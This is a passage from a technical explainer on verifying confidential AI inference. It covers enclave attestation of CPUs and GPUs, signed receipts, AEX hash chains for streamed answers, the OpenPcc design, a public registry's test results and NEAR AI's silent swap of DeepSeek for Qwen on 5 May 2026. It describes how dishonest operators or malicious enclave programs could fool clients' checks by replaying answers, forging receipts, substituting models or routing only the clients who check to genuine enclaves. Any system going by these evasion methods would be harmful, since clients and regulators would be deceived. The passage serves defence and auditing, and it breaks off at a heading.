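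If the clinic skips the list of approved releases, any program in a genuine, up-to-date TDX machine can pass the other checks. The operator could change the gateway to store a copy of every letter, run it in a real enclave and publish its new keys. The quote would correctly identify the altered program, but the clinic would accept it because it had no list to compare it with. According to the registry *Is private inference real yet?*, NEAR's gateway was accepting any TDX machine with current firmware in May 2026 because it had no such list for the machines that run models.

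Reproducible builds give the clinic the most direct evidence about a measurement. For Phala's operating system, dstack, zkSecurity's *Phala dstack* notes that a published tool can compute the expected values on a computer without TDX. Cohere says its code is open and builds reproducibly too. But Trail of Bits found that full reproducibility was still a problem for Meta, which limits what outside researchers can confirm about WhatsApp's enclaves.

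Public logs address the risk that an operator publishes one honest release and secretly runs another, or shows different releases to different customers. A logged release is visible to everyone, so a malicious one would leave a trace. Cohere's proxy accepts a list of expected measurements only if a valid signature ties the list to a known release process and to Rekor, a public log of software signatures. Tinfoil's proxy also checks the enclave against a public log.

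Blockchain records can also help control which enclaves receive keys. Phala's *Register Workload Measurements On-chain* describes a key server that looks up an enclave's measurements in an on-chain list before giving it any keys. Lit Protocol uses such a list for compose hashes. An enclave running an unlisted configuration could still start, but it would not receive the application's keys. The protection depends on who may add entries to the list. If only the operator can approve a new release, customers can see the change in the public record but have no say in it.

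Third-party reviewers can look for faults that none of these methods would reveal. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, eight of them high-severity, and Meta fully resolved 16 before launch. A review applies only to the version they examined, so a client still has to check that the measurement in the quote matches that version.

Phala publishes each production release of its gateway on GitHub, with the compose hash, the exact configuration file, the TLS keys and the expected values for the operating system. The clinic can copy the approved hash from there into its verifier. It should not copy the hash the gateway reports on first connection, because the check would then depend on trusting the gateway.

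Even then, Phala's verifier doesn't check whether the gateway is running the production or the development version of the operating system, and Phala directs customers to a separate dstack verifier for that. In May 2026 the registry reported that all the models Phala hosted itself were running on a development version, with a start-up script that let the operator log in remotely. The measurements covered that script, so the quotes were valid and anyone who read the configuration could have found the script.

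### What happens when the software changes?

Any change to the gateway's configuration, even a harmless one such as a security fix, changes the compose hash. A client that accepts only hashes on its list will stop working unless somebody approves the new hash before the update. Phala says it announces new values at least three days before an update, or with less notice if the change is urgent. The measurement of its key server can change without notice, so Phala advises customers to pin that server's root key instead.

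Three days may be enough for a company with security staff to rebuild the release and read what changed. A clinic probably has no one who can do that and would have to rely on someone else's review. The registry describes one way to share the work, in a change written for Hermes Agent, an open-source AI assistant. When NEAR updates its software, the client refuses to connect until someone reviews the new values and merges them into the client's public code.

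Cohere's approach causes fewer interruptions. On AMD systems, its proxy downloads new lists of measurements and installs them once it has verified the signature and log entry. Customers don't have to approve each update, but they do have to trust the release process. OpenGradient's local proxy relies on a blockchain registry of known builds by default, but customers can restrict it to one exact measurement. The strict setting seems better suited to a customer who would rather lose the service for a day than send data to unreviewed code.

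### Most clients check nothing

An ordinary program can use Phala's gateway if you change the address it connects to and its account key, but Phala says such a program does not verify the quote, pin the TLS key or check the receipt for each answer. Downloading the report and looking at it doesn't count as verification either. Tinfoil's *Coding agents* likewise says that OpenAI-compatible programs don't attest their connections, and strongly recommends Tinfoil's proxy.

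If the clinic uses an ordinary program, it trusts the operator to have put the enclave at the gateway's web address. Checks by other customers give the clinic some protection, since they may expose a bad release. But a client must request a report to verify it, so a dishonest operator could send customers who request one to the real enclave and everyone else to an ordinary server.

Controlling who can obtain web certificates would make that harder. Phala's *Domain attestation* describes evidence that, for gateways on its cloud platform, the private keys for a domain's certificates exist only inside the enclave and only an account the enclave controls can obtain new certificates. The evidence also accounts for every certificate issued in the past. If that evidence holds, an ordinary browser or program that reaches the domain over HTTPS has reached the enclave. Somebody still has to check the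 certificate records, and may discover a false certificate only after an attacker has used it.

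## What does a signed answer prove?

The clinic's checks so far all happen before the model writes anything, and they show which program holds the gateway's private keys. If the summary is then signed with the receipt-signing key in Phala's attested keyset, the clinic can connect the summary to that program.

Unlike a verified connection, a signature also gives the clinic something it can later show to others, such as a regulator investigating a prescribing error.

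### Signing two hashes

In its simplest form, a signed answer covers only two hashes. Phala's *Signature* describes an older format, which the gateway still supports for older clients. The gateway signs the text

H(q):H(a),

where q is the body of the request, a is the response and H is a hash function. The clinic hashes its own copies of both, compares the results with the signed text and verifies the signature. It also has to link the signer's address to a fresh attestation report, because otherwise the signature could be anyone's. If someone changes a dose in the summary, H(a) won't match. If someone attaches the signature from another patient's request, H(q) won't match.

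However, the signed text has no date. Suppose the clinic asks the same question every morning, such as whether a drug has been recalled. An attacker who controls the delivery of answers could resend Monday's answer and signature on Tuesday, and both hashes would match.

OpenGradient's enclave adds a timestamp t and signs

H(H(q) ‖ H(a) ‖ t).

A client could then reject Monday's answer as too old, provided the enclave's clock is right. AWS Nitro enclaves take their time from the host machine, according to *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft specification for receipts from models in enclaves. OpenGradient uses Nitro, so whoever runs the host may be able to influence t. The system in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) avoids this by getting a timestamp from an independent authority before the enclave signs. AIR also lets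 the client supply a nonce that the receipt repeats, which prevents replays without relying on a clock.

### Phala's receipt

Phala's gateway now signs a longer record, the receipt. According to Phala's *Receipt*, it includes the time, the model that the client asked for, the digest of the gateway's keyset and a log of events. The log can contain seven types of event, and the clinic can check only some of them against its own copies:

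| Event | What the gateway records | Can the clinic check it? |
|---|---|---|
| `request.received` | Hash of the request as it arrived | Yes |
| `middleware.forwarded` | Hash of the request after the operator's middleware | Only if the middleware changed nothing |
| `route.selected` | The chosen route | No |
| `request.forwarded` | Hash of the request sent upstream | Only if the gateway changed nothing |
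| `upstream.verified` | Result of the check on the upstream, and a session number | Partly, through the session record |
| `response.received` | Hash of the provider's response | Only if the gateway changed nothing |
| `response.returned` | Hash of the response sent to the client | Yes |

To verify the receipt, the clinic first confirms that the keyset digest matches the attestation report it has already checked. It then finds the signing key in that keyset and verifies the signature over everything in the receipt except the signature field. Next, it compares the first and last hashes in the log with its own request and response. Finally, it confirms that the gateway required a check on the upstream and recorded that the check passed.

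Phala argues that this is stronger than a single signature on the response, because the user can see which route handled the request and which proof the gateway checked first. The log is more informative. If the hashes of the received and forwarded requests differ, the clinic knows the request changed in between. But it can't tell from the hashes what changed, because a harmless edit to the model's name alters the hash as completely as a missing paragraph does.

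The clinic also has to trust the gateway's program for most of the middle of the log. Phala's *Verify a Response* describes a receipt event on its own as "an assertion by the attested gateway". For the upstream check, the clinic can examine the session record, which contains the evidence that the gateway examined. According to Phala's *Receipts and Sessions*, the session number is a hash of the full record, so nobody can alter the record without changing its number. A July 2026 version of Phala's *Get Session* labels each claim in the record by its source: the hardware, the verifier's calculation, the provider or the gateway's operator. In the sample record, the hardware proves that the upstream runs in an enclave, but the status of its graphics processor is "Unknown".

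### Did the route follow the client's instructions?

A receipt can accurately record a route that the clinic never wanted. The gateway in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* therefore takes a contract from the client with the request. The contract lists the permitted routes, which may be tried first, which failures justify switching to another, the maximum number of attempts and the prices.

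Suppose the clinic wants provider A and accepts provider B only if A times out. The client's check rejects a signed record that shows only a success at B, even though B is on the list, but accepts one that shows a timeout at A and then a success at B. When the team removed the failed first attempt from a record, the client's software rejected the record.

The signed record also includes the charge. With nᵢ input tokens, of which n꜀ came from a cache, and nₒ output tokens, the charge is

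β = (λᵢ(nᵢ − n꜀) + λ꜀n꜀ + λₒnₒ) / 1,000,000,

where each λ is a price per million tokens. Say the prices are $3 for input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. A request with 2,000 input tokens, 500 of them cached, and 300 output tokens should cost (4,500 + 150 + 4,500) / 1,000,000 dollars, or $0.00915. This would expose a gateway that inflated its token counts, as some of those in Wu and colleagues' study appeared to do. It wouldn't expose a provider that did the same, because the enclave takes the counts from the provider.

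### AEX: signing answers that pass through several services

Services between the client and the model often have good reasons to change a request or an answer. They fill in default settings, remove sensitive details or combine a stream into one message. A simple comparison of hashes would flag all of these changes as tampering. AEX, which Guan proposed in March 2026, lets each service sign for the changes it makes. A provider, a gateway or an enclave can sign the final response.

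#### Committing to the request

The same request can look different on the wire if a service reorders its fields or writes 1 as 1.0. AEX therefore puts the request into canonical JSON, using the JCS rules that Phala also applies to its keyset, before hashing it. The client chooses how much of the request the hash covers:

| Binding mode | What the hash covers |
|---|---|
| `full` | The entire request |
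| `top_level_exclude` | Everything except the top-level fields that the client names |
| `top_level_include` | Only the top-level fields that the client names |

The last mode also records which named fields were absent. If the clinic names "tools" but sends none, a service that adds some will cause a mismatch. Fields the clinic doesn't name are not protected, so if it binds only its messages, a gateway can change the model's name without affecting the hash.

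If R is the request, B the binding mode with its list of fields, and N an optional nonce, the request commitment is

r = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ JCS(R, B, N)),

where JCS(R, B, N) stands for the canonical form of the selected fields, the binding rule and the nonce. The fixed label at the front prevents anyone from passing off a hash made for one purpose as a hash made for another. The client can also mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

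#### Signing for a rewritten request

Suppose a gateway adds an instruction to reply in British English. The request the model receives now has a different commitment, e. The gateway signs a record with r as the input, e as the output, and a label for the policy it applied. If a second service makes another change, its record must have e as its input. Every step uses the same binding mode and nonce, so a service can't hide a change by switching to a looser rule.

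The clinic can then see which services rewrote its request and in what order. It can refuse the answer if it doesn't trust one of them. But the records don't have to reveal the added text, and a valid signature doesn't show that the change was reasonable.

#### Committing to a stream

For a complete answer in one piece, AEX hashes the canonical JSON of the whole response. For a streamed answer, which arrives in chunks, it builds a chain of hashes. If Cᵢ is chunk number i, then

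Hᵢ = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ JCS(Cᵢ)),

chain₀ = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ r ‖ e),

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ).

If nobody rewrote the request, e equals r. The signature on the last chunk covers the final value of the chain.

SHA-256 is impractical to work out by hand, but simple arithmetic can stand in for it. Suppose the clinic's summary arrives in three chunks:

1. "Chest infection, improving."
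2. "Allergic to penicillin."
3. "Review in two weeks."

Let the numbers 4, 7 and 2 represent the three texts. Replace Hᵢ with ten times the chunk's position plus its number, which gives 14, 27 and 32. Let the request set the starting value at 5. At each step, multiply the previous value by 3, add the chunk's value and keep the last two digits:

3 × 5 + 14 = 29

3 × 29 + 27 = 114, which becomes 14

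3 × 14 + 32 = 74

The signer signs 74. The clinic repeats the calculation on the chunks it receives:

| What reaches the clinic | Chain values | Does the last value match 74? |
|---|---|---|
| All three chunks in order | 29, 14, 74 | Yes |
| Chunk 2 deleted | 29, 9 | No |
| Chunks 2 and 3 swapped | 29, 9, 64 | No |
| Chunk 3 cut off, its signature moved to chunk 2 | 29, 14 | No |
| All three chunks, but for a request with starting value 6 | 32, 23, 1 | No |

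If an attacker cuts the stream after chunk 2, the clinic never receives the final signature, so it knows the answer is incomplete. With numbers this small, an attacker could easily invent other chunks that also lead to 74, but SHA-256 makes that infeasible.

Phala's single hash over the whole streamed response would detect the same changes, but only after the stream ends. AEX can verify part of an answer before then.

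#### Two ways to verify a stream

In AEX's first streaming mode, called source-stream prefix mode, the client receives the signer's stream unchanged, and the signer can add checkpoints, which are signatures over the chain so far. In the example, a checkpoint after chunk 2 would cover the value 14, so the clinic could rely on the allergy warning even if the connection failed before chunk 3. A coding agent could likewise wait for a checkpoint before running a command, if the signer placed checkpoints often enough.

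This mode fails if a gateway changes the stream. Even merging two chunks without altering a word produces a different chain. AEX then uses complete-output-lineage mode. The original signer commits to its complete answer, and each later service signs a record linking the version it received to the version it passed on. The last record must match what the client received. AEX forbids checkpoints in this mode because a checkpoint on the original stream could mislead the client about the altered one. The client must therefore treat the whole answer as unverified until the final signature arrives.

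The client may never see the original answer. A trusted gateway could delete the penicillin warning, label the change as redaction and sign it, and the records would still link correctly. Guan says that AEX does not prove that such a change was correct, reasonable or minimal.

Guan's prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, which included tampered and truncated streams. Verification took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. The tests used a simulated provider on a single machine, so they show that the protocol can work but not that different companies' services would work together.

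### What follows from a valid signature?

If the signature is valid and the signing key appears in a quote that the clinic has checked, the holder of an attested key signed this request together with this response. As long as the hardware has kept the key secret, that holder is the measured program. The clinic also knows that neither text has changed since it was signed.

A signed answer doesn't prove that the summary is accurate. Tsyrulnikov notes that the two hashes also don't prove that the response is the model's output for that request. A program could hash the clinic's letter and a summary taken from a file, then sign both hashes. It could also add a hidden instruction after hashing the request, or run different weights from the ones it names.

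A receipt with more fields doesn't necessarily prove more. AIR receipts have up to 18 fields, including a hash of the model, and Tsyrulnikov sorts them by how a reader could confirm them. For 12 of the fields, the reader has to trust the signing program. One of these records whether the program is running in "production" or "evaluation" mode. A program can falsely report "production", so the draft lets clients use this field to reject a receipt but not as a reason to trust one. Four fields can be compared with something the reader may already have: the request, the response, the nonce and a known hash of the model. A matching model hash shows which files the program named, but not that it loaded them.

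The last two fields, a hash of the attestation document and a copy of the enclave's measurements, relate to the hardware. The program, not the hardware, wrote the copy, so the reader needs to compare it with the quote. The quote usually dates from when the program started, so it doesn't show when a particular answer was produced.

An enclave can sign a fuller record of what the model received. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the enclave hashes the complete input, including the system prompt, the scoring rubric and the application. An auditor with copies of the prompt and rubric could check that two applicants faced the same instructions, but an applicant without them couldn't recompute the hash. Everyone also relies on the enclave's program to give the model the text it hashed.

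### Checking an answer months later

Anyone can verify a digital signature without the signer's help, so the regulator could in principle check the summary long after the clinic received it. For an answer from Phala's gateway, the clinic would need to have kept:

- the exact bytes of the request and the response;
- the receipt and the session record it refers to;
- the attestation report, the nonce and Intel's certificate data from that time;
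- the approved measurements, with the source code or review behind them.

The first item is easy to lose because many programs keep only the text of an answer, while Phala's hash of a streamed response also covers the formatting that separates the chunks. The clinic also has to download the records itself, because Phala releases a receipt only to the account key that made the request. The sample session in Phala's *Get Session* has a retention deadline five minutes after the gateway established it, so the clinic's software should save the session promptly.

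A customer should save the evidence behind a signature check, not just the result. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* describes a router that can verify a provider's signature for the customer and add the field `tee_verified: true` to the response. A customer who relies on that field alone is trusting the router and has no evidence that an outsider could check.

The regulator would still know less than the clinic did at the time. The clinic chose the nonce, so it knows the attestation was fresh. Someone who didn't choose or see the nonce can't infer that from the record, and the time in the receipt comes from the signing program. A public log with its own timestamps could show that the receipt existed by a certain date.

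The regulator also can't tell whether it has seen every receipt. The clinic could have requested five summaries and kept only the one it liked. AIR numbers the receipts within a session, and a gap may mean that one is missing. But the numbering starts over when the program restarts, and an unbroken sequence doesn't prove that the clinic handed over everything. Tsyrulnikov adds that even a public log can't reveal a receipt that nobody submitted to it.

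Sharing a receipt can also reveal what the response said. If a patient's test result could only be "positive" or "negative", anyone who knew the rest of the response could hash both versions and see which one matched the receipt. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this guessing, but then the regulator needs both that value and the response to verify the receipt.

### What if the signer is dishonest?

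Keeping the signing key in an enclave prevents the operator from using it directly, but the program that holds the key may be malicious. Tsyrulnikov warns that such a program can issue valid receipts for inferences that never took place, so the clinic's trust in a receipt still depends on somebody having read the code.

An attacker who steals the key can sign receipts from any machine and date them before the theft. The attacker could also attach the hash of an attestation report from a different enclave. A client that checked only the signature and that hash would accept the receipt, so it must also confirm that the report contains the signing key. AIR requires enclaves to use this key only for receipts, so that nobody can present a signature from another protocol as a receipt.

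A dishonest gateway may withhold the evidence, so the client in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* can display text as it arrives but treats the answer as unconfirmed until it has a valid final record. The clinic could likewise let a doctor read the summary straight away, but file it in the patient's notes only after verifying the receipt.

Even a receipt from a dishonest signer has some value, because the signer can't later deny having signed that answer. If the clinic can show by other means that the answer was false or came from the wrong model, the receipt is evidence against the signer. *EigenAI* (2026) builds on this by having operators sign hashes of the request and the output, and run the model so that the same request on the same type of hardware and software always produces identical bytes. Someone with access to the request and the model can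 then rerun the request, and a different result would contradict the operator's signature.

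## How does the gateway check the machine that runs the model?

Phala's receipt records that the machine behind the gateway passed the gateway's check. How much that check can establish depends on the evidence the machine produces. In a machine that serves a language model, the central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and the program that serves the model, while the graphics processor (GPU) does nearly all the arithmetic. A CPU enclave protects only the CPU and its memory, so if the serving program copied the clinic's letter to an ordinary GPU, the operator could read it there or tamper with the calculation.

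Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, but Intel (2026) warns in its guide to GPU attestation that a GPU isn't a complete enclave by itself. The GPU needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU to set it up and exchange encrypted data with it. So the gateway has to check that the virtual machine is running the expected software, that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and that the virtual machine is using that GPU.

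### What the GPU's report shows

Nvidia documents only part of its design, and much of the software is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by observing the H100's driver. When the virtual machine starts, the driver inside it and the GPU agree on a secret, from which both derive keys to encrypt the data sent between them. The GPU can only compute on unencrypted data, so a hardware firewall blocks the host from reaching its protected memory. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. When the team tried to read the registers from the host, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what those registers are for.

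The GPU then has to prove its identity to a verifier, usually a program in the same virtual machine:

1. The verifier follows the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
2. It sends the GPU a nonce, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.
3. The GPU returns a report that includes the nonce. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret burned into the chip and from measurements of its firmware.
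4. The verifier compares the hashes in the report, which cover firmware and settings, with the values Nvidia publishes for that version.

If everything matches, a genuine Nvidia GPU is running known firmware in confidential mode. Intel's sample results also include the driver version and show that debugging is off.

The GPU report contains nothing about Llama, the letter or the summary, and it does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. An operator could keep one H100 idle in confidential mode, collect a fresh report from it whenever a customer asked, and run the model on an ordinary GPU elsewhere. Phala's *TCB and Claims* states that a verified GPU report does not by itself prove which weights or serving software are in use, and that it does not prove the link between CPU and GPU for every provider.

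Even a properly attached GPU may not receive its commands intact. On one of the six data paths that Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined, the driver encrypted the commands' contents but left the queue's position markers exposed. A malicious host might change these markers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The team presents this as a possible weakness, not a demonstrated attack on a model's answers. They couldn't assess the path used by CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI programs run, because its code is closed-source.

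### Connecting the GPU to the CPU

The program in the CPU enclave can link the GPU's attestation to the summary. Suppose its source code shows that it challenges the attached GPU, starts the model only if the GPU's report is valid, and sends the model's arithmetic to that GPU. The CPU's quote shows that this program is running and holds a particular key. If the summary arrives over a connection that uses that key, the gateway can infer that the attested GPU computed it. This inference depends mostly on the CPU's measurement and on somebody having read the code.

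The TDX quote and the GPU's attestation report can be combined or sent separately. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report into the part of the TDX quote that software can fill in. Intel's signature then covers both, so nobody can later swap in a report from another GPU. Intel's verification service receives them separately, checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's service, and returns one signed token with both results. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's service issues no token. A local verifier can check the GPU's report instead, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data.

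Under either method, a dishonest program in the virtual machine could supply a report from a GPU somewhere else, so the verifier must still check the program's measurement. Some systems also make cheating harder by keeping the machine's disk encrypted until attestation succeeds. Agar's *Private AI inference* describes this arrangement at Chutes, one of the upstreams behind Phala's gateway.

### OpenPcc

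*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open design that joins CPU and GPU attestation and leaves the final check to the client. Its prototype runs Llama-3 8B on one H100 attached to a TDX virtual machine, the inference node. A request works like this:

1. When the node starts, it creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the virtual machine.
2. The gateway asks the node for an attestation. The node collects evidence from both processors and sends it to Intel's service along with its public key, k.
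3. Intel's service returns a signed token that contains both results and the value u = SHA-512(v ‖ k), where v is a nonce chosen by the service.
4. The client receives the token and k through the gateway. It verifies Intel's signature, compares the results with its own policy and recomputes u.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of k's private half can read it.

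If the gateway substituted its own key, u wouldn't match. The gateway therefore never sees the plain text and doesn't have to be trusted with the check. It only stores tokens and passes on encrypted messages, and in the team's tests it ran on an ordinary virtual machine. The client doesn't choose v, so it relies on the token's expiry, 300 seconds after issue, to rule out old evidence.

Collecting and verifying the evidence took about 2,032 milliseconds, or 3,305 on a cold start. The client's own checks took 1.53. If N requests share a token, the cost per request in milliseconds is

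c = 2,032 / N + 1.53,

which comes to 21.9 for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000.

The team also measured how much the whole system slowed the model down, compared with the same model behind the same gateway with the hardware protection turned off. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, the median increase in the wait for the first token was 6.73 percent. The increase was largest, at 28.9 percent, for a single short prompt, and was less than 1 percent under the heaviest load. After the first token, the median loss of speed was 3.78 percent. With slowdowns of this size, speed is not much of a reason to leave the GPU out of the check.

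The prototype is less strict than the design. Its client accepts a processor whose firmware status is "OutOfDate". Among the client's listed checks, the only measurement of the virtual machine's software is MRTD. It covers the virtual firmware, so someone could modify the serving program without changing MRTD. *OpenPcc* gives its own design full marks for reproducible builds in a comparison with six others, but the team has not yet produced an image that outsiders can rebuild.

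The clinic's model, Llama 3.3 70B, wouldn't fit on the prototype either, because its weights take up about 140 gigabytes and the H100 in the test had 80. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* explains that GPUs of the H100's generation have two confidential modes, one that gives a virtual machine a single GPU and another that gives it all eight on a board. Intel's service can check up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall verdict plus details for each GPU. The OpenPcc team says it is still unclear how a single token should describe all the machines when a model is spread over several.

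### One gateway, several kinds of evidence

OpenPcc's client can check the nodes itself because every node produces the same kind of token. Phala's gateway has to handle several companies' systems, and even one company's machines can differ. *Tinfoil Verification* (2026) lists AMD processors for Tinfoil's routers and an Intel processor for the machine that serves Llama 3.3 70B.

The gateway therefore has an adapter for each provider, a piece of code that fetches the provider's evidence and knows how to check it. Besides a verdict, the adapter must return something that ties the connection to the verified machine, such as a key. Phala's documentation and public code describe several kinds:

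| Provider | What the gateway ties the request to |
|---|---|
| Phala's own machines | The TLS key in the model machine's quote |
| NEAR AI | The TLS key in NEAR's attestation report |
| Chutes | An encryption key that the adapter has verified |
| Privatemode | The measured image of a proxy that runs alongside the gateway, and a credential the two share |

Repeating a two-second check for every request would be slow, so the gateway described in Phala's *Attested Routing* keeps each result for a short time and refreshes it in the background. It still compares the provider's key with the verified one on every connection. If they differ, the gateway verifies the provider again and retries. If the keys still don't match, it refuses to send the prompt.

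The key makes a stored result safer to use. If an enclave loses its key when it restarts, as OpenPcc's does, an operator can't pass the check, restart the machine with a different program and keep receiving prompts under the old result. But a stored result can be out of date, for example if Nvidia has revoked a certificate since the check.

The gateway must also fail closed when it falls back to another provider. If the first provider is busy, the gateway must check the second one too, or it could send the clinic's letter to an unprotected server. Phala's gateway checks each candidate separately and returns an error if none passes. It also rejects security instructions that it can't parse. For example, if a customer's program writes "yes" where the gateway expects the value true, the request fails. A less strict gateway might ignore the instruction and send the prompt to any server, protected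 or not.

A customer who has inspected one verified connection can restrict later requests to it. When the gateway refreshes its evidence, the connection gets a new identifier, and the customer's requests fail until the customer picks a current identifier.

### Relying on the gateway's verdict

Phala's *Channel Binding* says that customers verify that the gateway enforced the link to the provider, rather than enforcing it themselves. The clinic therefore doesn't have to learn each provider's format. But a mistake in an adapter affects every customer who relies on that adapter, and attestation won't reveal the mistake.

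Miller's registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, reported a mistake of this kind in May 2026. Phala's verification library was reading the tokens issued by Nvidia's and Intel's services without checking their signatures. The danger depends on how a token reaches the library. A token fetched directly from Nvidia over TLS would be hard to alter, but a provider that supplied the token itself could change a failing result to a passing one. Phala's gateway uses the same library for Tinfoil, NEAR, Chutes and Phala's own machines. Phala announced the gateway in June, after this report, so the report doesn't show that the gateway launched with the fault.

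An adapter can also work properly while the gateway ignores its result. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) audited Venice's encrypted mode. Phala ran the enclave that decrypted the prompts and checked the next machine. Customers could see only the enclave's report of that check. Bednar found that on Venice's route, the enclave recorded the result but did not block requests when the check failed. Phala now says that a failed check stops every request on its own service, but that doesn't establish whether the same is true of Venice's route.

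#### Passing on the raw evidence

The clinic can check the evidence in Phala's session record with different software instead of relying on the verdict. The list of current sessions is public, and the clinic can inspect a session before it sends the letter. But the clinic didn't choose the nonce in that evidence, so it still depends on the gateway to ensure that the evidence is fresh.

The record also marks each claim as asserted, refuted or unknown. The overall result can be "verified" even when the record marks the claim that the provider's firmware is up to date as "refuted". Phala lets customers decide whether to accept that, and advises them to treat "unknown" as unproven. Customers who want direct hardware proof of the enclave have to exclude Privatemode, because Phala's verifier infers Privatemode's enclave claim from the measured proxy and how the proxy obtains its secrets.

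A customer who uses only one provider can check that provider's machines directly. NEAR AI's *nearai cloud verifier* sends a fresh nonce, checks that the model machine's quote contains both the nonce and the machine's signing key, and submits the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Cohere's proxy for AMD machines also sends GPU evidence to Nvidia, according to the company's *Verifying deployment*. The client teep implements its own checks for several providers, including Venice, NEAR and Chutes, but someone has to update it whenever a provider changes its format.

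In August 2026 NEAR AI began sending evidence to Intel's service and giving customers Intel's signed token. NEAR acknowledged that until then the main way to verify had depended on the operator, although NEAR also published the raw evidence. Intel's token is an improvement for customers who would never have examined that evidence. NEAR's announcement describes checks on the TDX quote and the processor's firmware, but doesn't mention the GPU or a list of approved NEAR software.

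### What the public registry found

Miller's registry tests how much of this evidence an outsider can actually obtain. Every day at 13:17 UTC, a program requests attestation for each listed model, saves the results and updates a public page. The code and data are public too, so anyone can repeat a test. The page has seven columns for individual checks and an eighth for the overall result:

| Column | What the program looks for |
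|---|---|
| Nonce bound | The fresh number it sent |
| TDX quote | A valid quote from an Intel processor |
| report_data binds key | The service's key inside that quote |
| GPU attested | Valid evidence from an Nvidia GPU |
| Key derives to addr | A match between the key and the stated signing address |
| compose_hash committed | The hash of the application's configuration |
| Backend attested | Evidence for the machine behind a gateway |

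The snapshot from May 2026 has 22 entries from four services: NEAR AI, Tinfoil, Venice and RedPill, which offered models under Phala's name.

| Result | Entries | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Backend check failed | 7 | NEAR AI (4), RedPill (2), Venice (1) |
| No evidence obtained | 11 | Tinfoil (6), Venice (3), NEAR AI (2) |
| Some evidence, but no backend result | 4 | RedPill (4) |

All seven failures involved NEAR's system, which the RedPill and Venice entries among them also used. All seven passed the checks on the nonce, the quote, the key and the GPU, so a customer who looked only for a valid GPU report would have accepted them. The GPU passes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the registry used Phala's library, which did not check signatures.

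Venice's GLM-5 was the only one of the 22 entries to pass overall, and it passed even though its backend check had failed. The overall result counts only the checks the registry requires for each type of service.

The eleven blank entries don't show that the models ran unprotected, but a clinic that got the same response that day would have had nothing to check. NEAR no longer recognised two of the model names. Two requests to Venice timed out after a minute, and a third model had no attestation available. The program couldn't connect to two of Tinfoil's addresses. Tinfoil's other four entries, including Llama 3.3 70B, were blank without a stated reason, although a manual audit had earned Tinfoil the higher of the registry's two ratings.

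Two of the four RedPill entries in the last row ran on Phala's own machines, where there was probably no separate backend to test. The other two went through Chutes, whose evidence gave the registry no GPU result or configuration hash, so the registry could not identify the software that was running.

These are results from one snapshot of a small list. Bednar reported in August that the registry was by then testing about twenty providers.

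NEAR had already fixed part of its problem before the May snapshot. Until the spring, its operator could rewrite the address that the gateway used to find the model machines. In March and April, NEAR removed that address and made the gateway check each machine's TDX quote, application measurement and GPU evidence before using the machine. The registry described the gap as narrowed but not closed because the list of approved software was still missing. Hermes Agent makes up for this by using its own list on the user's side. It also compares the model's name with the one requested, and this check exposed a substitution in May.

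## Does the evidence show which model answered?

The evidence shows which model answered only if the service's developers tied the model's weights to the measurement. Several of the services described so far do not prove that link, so their customers have little evidence beyond the model's name.

### The substitution of 5 May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NEAR AI's attested service was answering requests for DeepSeek-V3.1 with a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights and the Qwen model has 122 billion. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, Hermes Agent detected the substitution by comparing the requested model name with the one the service reported.

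The hardware checks would not have caught it. A machine running Qwen can be a genuine enclave, with a valid quote, a fresh nonce, a bound key and a GPU in confidential mode. A signature over the request and response would also have been valid. Even a list of approved software for the whole service would have accepted the machine if the list included the Qwen configuration. Hermes keeps a separate list for each model, which might have rejected the machine even without the name check, but according to the registry, the name check rejected it.

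Comparing names is still a weak test. It worked because the service reported Qwen's name. A program written to report DeepSeek's name while running Qwen would have passed the test.

The registry labels the substitution "silent" but includes no explanation for it. Error messages in the same snapshot show that NEAR's service supports aliases for model names, so someone may have pointed an old name at a newer model. It could also have been a mistake, or a way to save money. The service reported the model's true name, which is weak evidence that the operator wasn't determined to hide the change.

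### Why a measurement can leave out the weights

*How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) explains that the hardware measures an enclave as it starts, before the serving program reads the weights from disk. An ordinary measurement therefore identifies the serving program but not the model it will run.

The usual solution is to measure two things at the start: a hash of the expected weights, and code that rejects any others. Let W be the Llama files that Meta published, and let w be their hash, the weight commitment. The designers put w into a configuration file that the measurement m covers. The clinic can then conclude that the program loaded W if all of these hold:

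- the quote contains m;
- m belongs to a program and a configuration that the clinic can inspect, and the configuration contains w;
- the program refuses to load files that don't match w;
- w is the value that anyone gets by hashing Meta's files.

The hardware attests only to the first. Someone has to read the source code to confirm that the program rejects other files and generates its answers with these weights, not with a second model on the same machine. Someone also has to download Meta's files and compute w from them.

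A model name in a text field isn't tied to particular weights. The name in an API response is whatever the program puts there. A name in the measured configuration is somewhat better evidence, because the operator can't change it without changing m. But if the program downloads whatever files currently carry that name, the weights can change while the name and the measurement stay the same.

### Ways to tie the weights to the measurement

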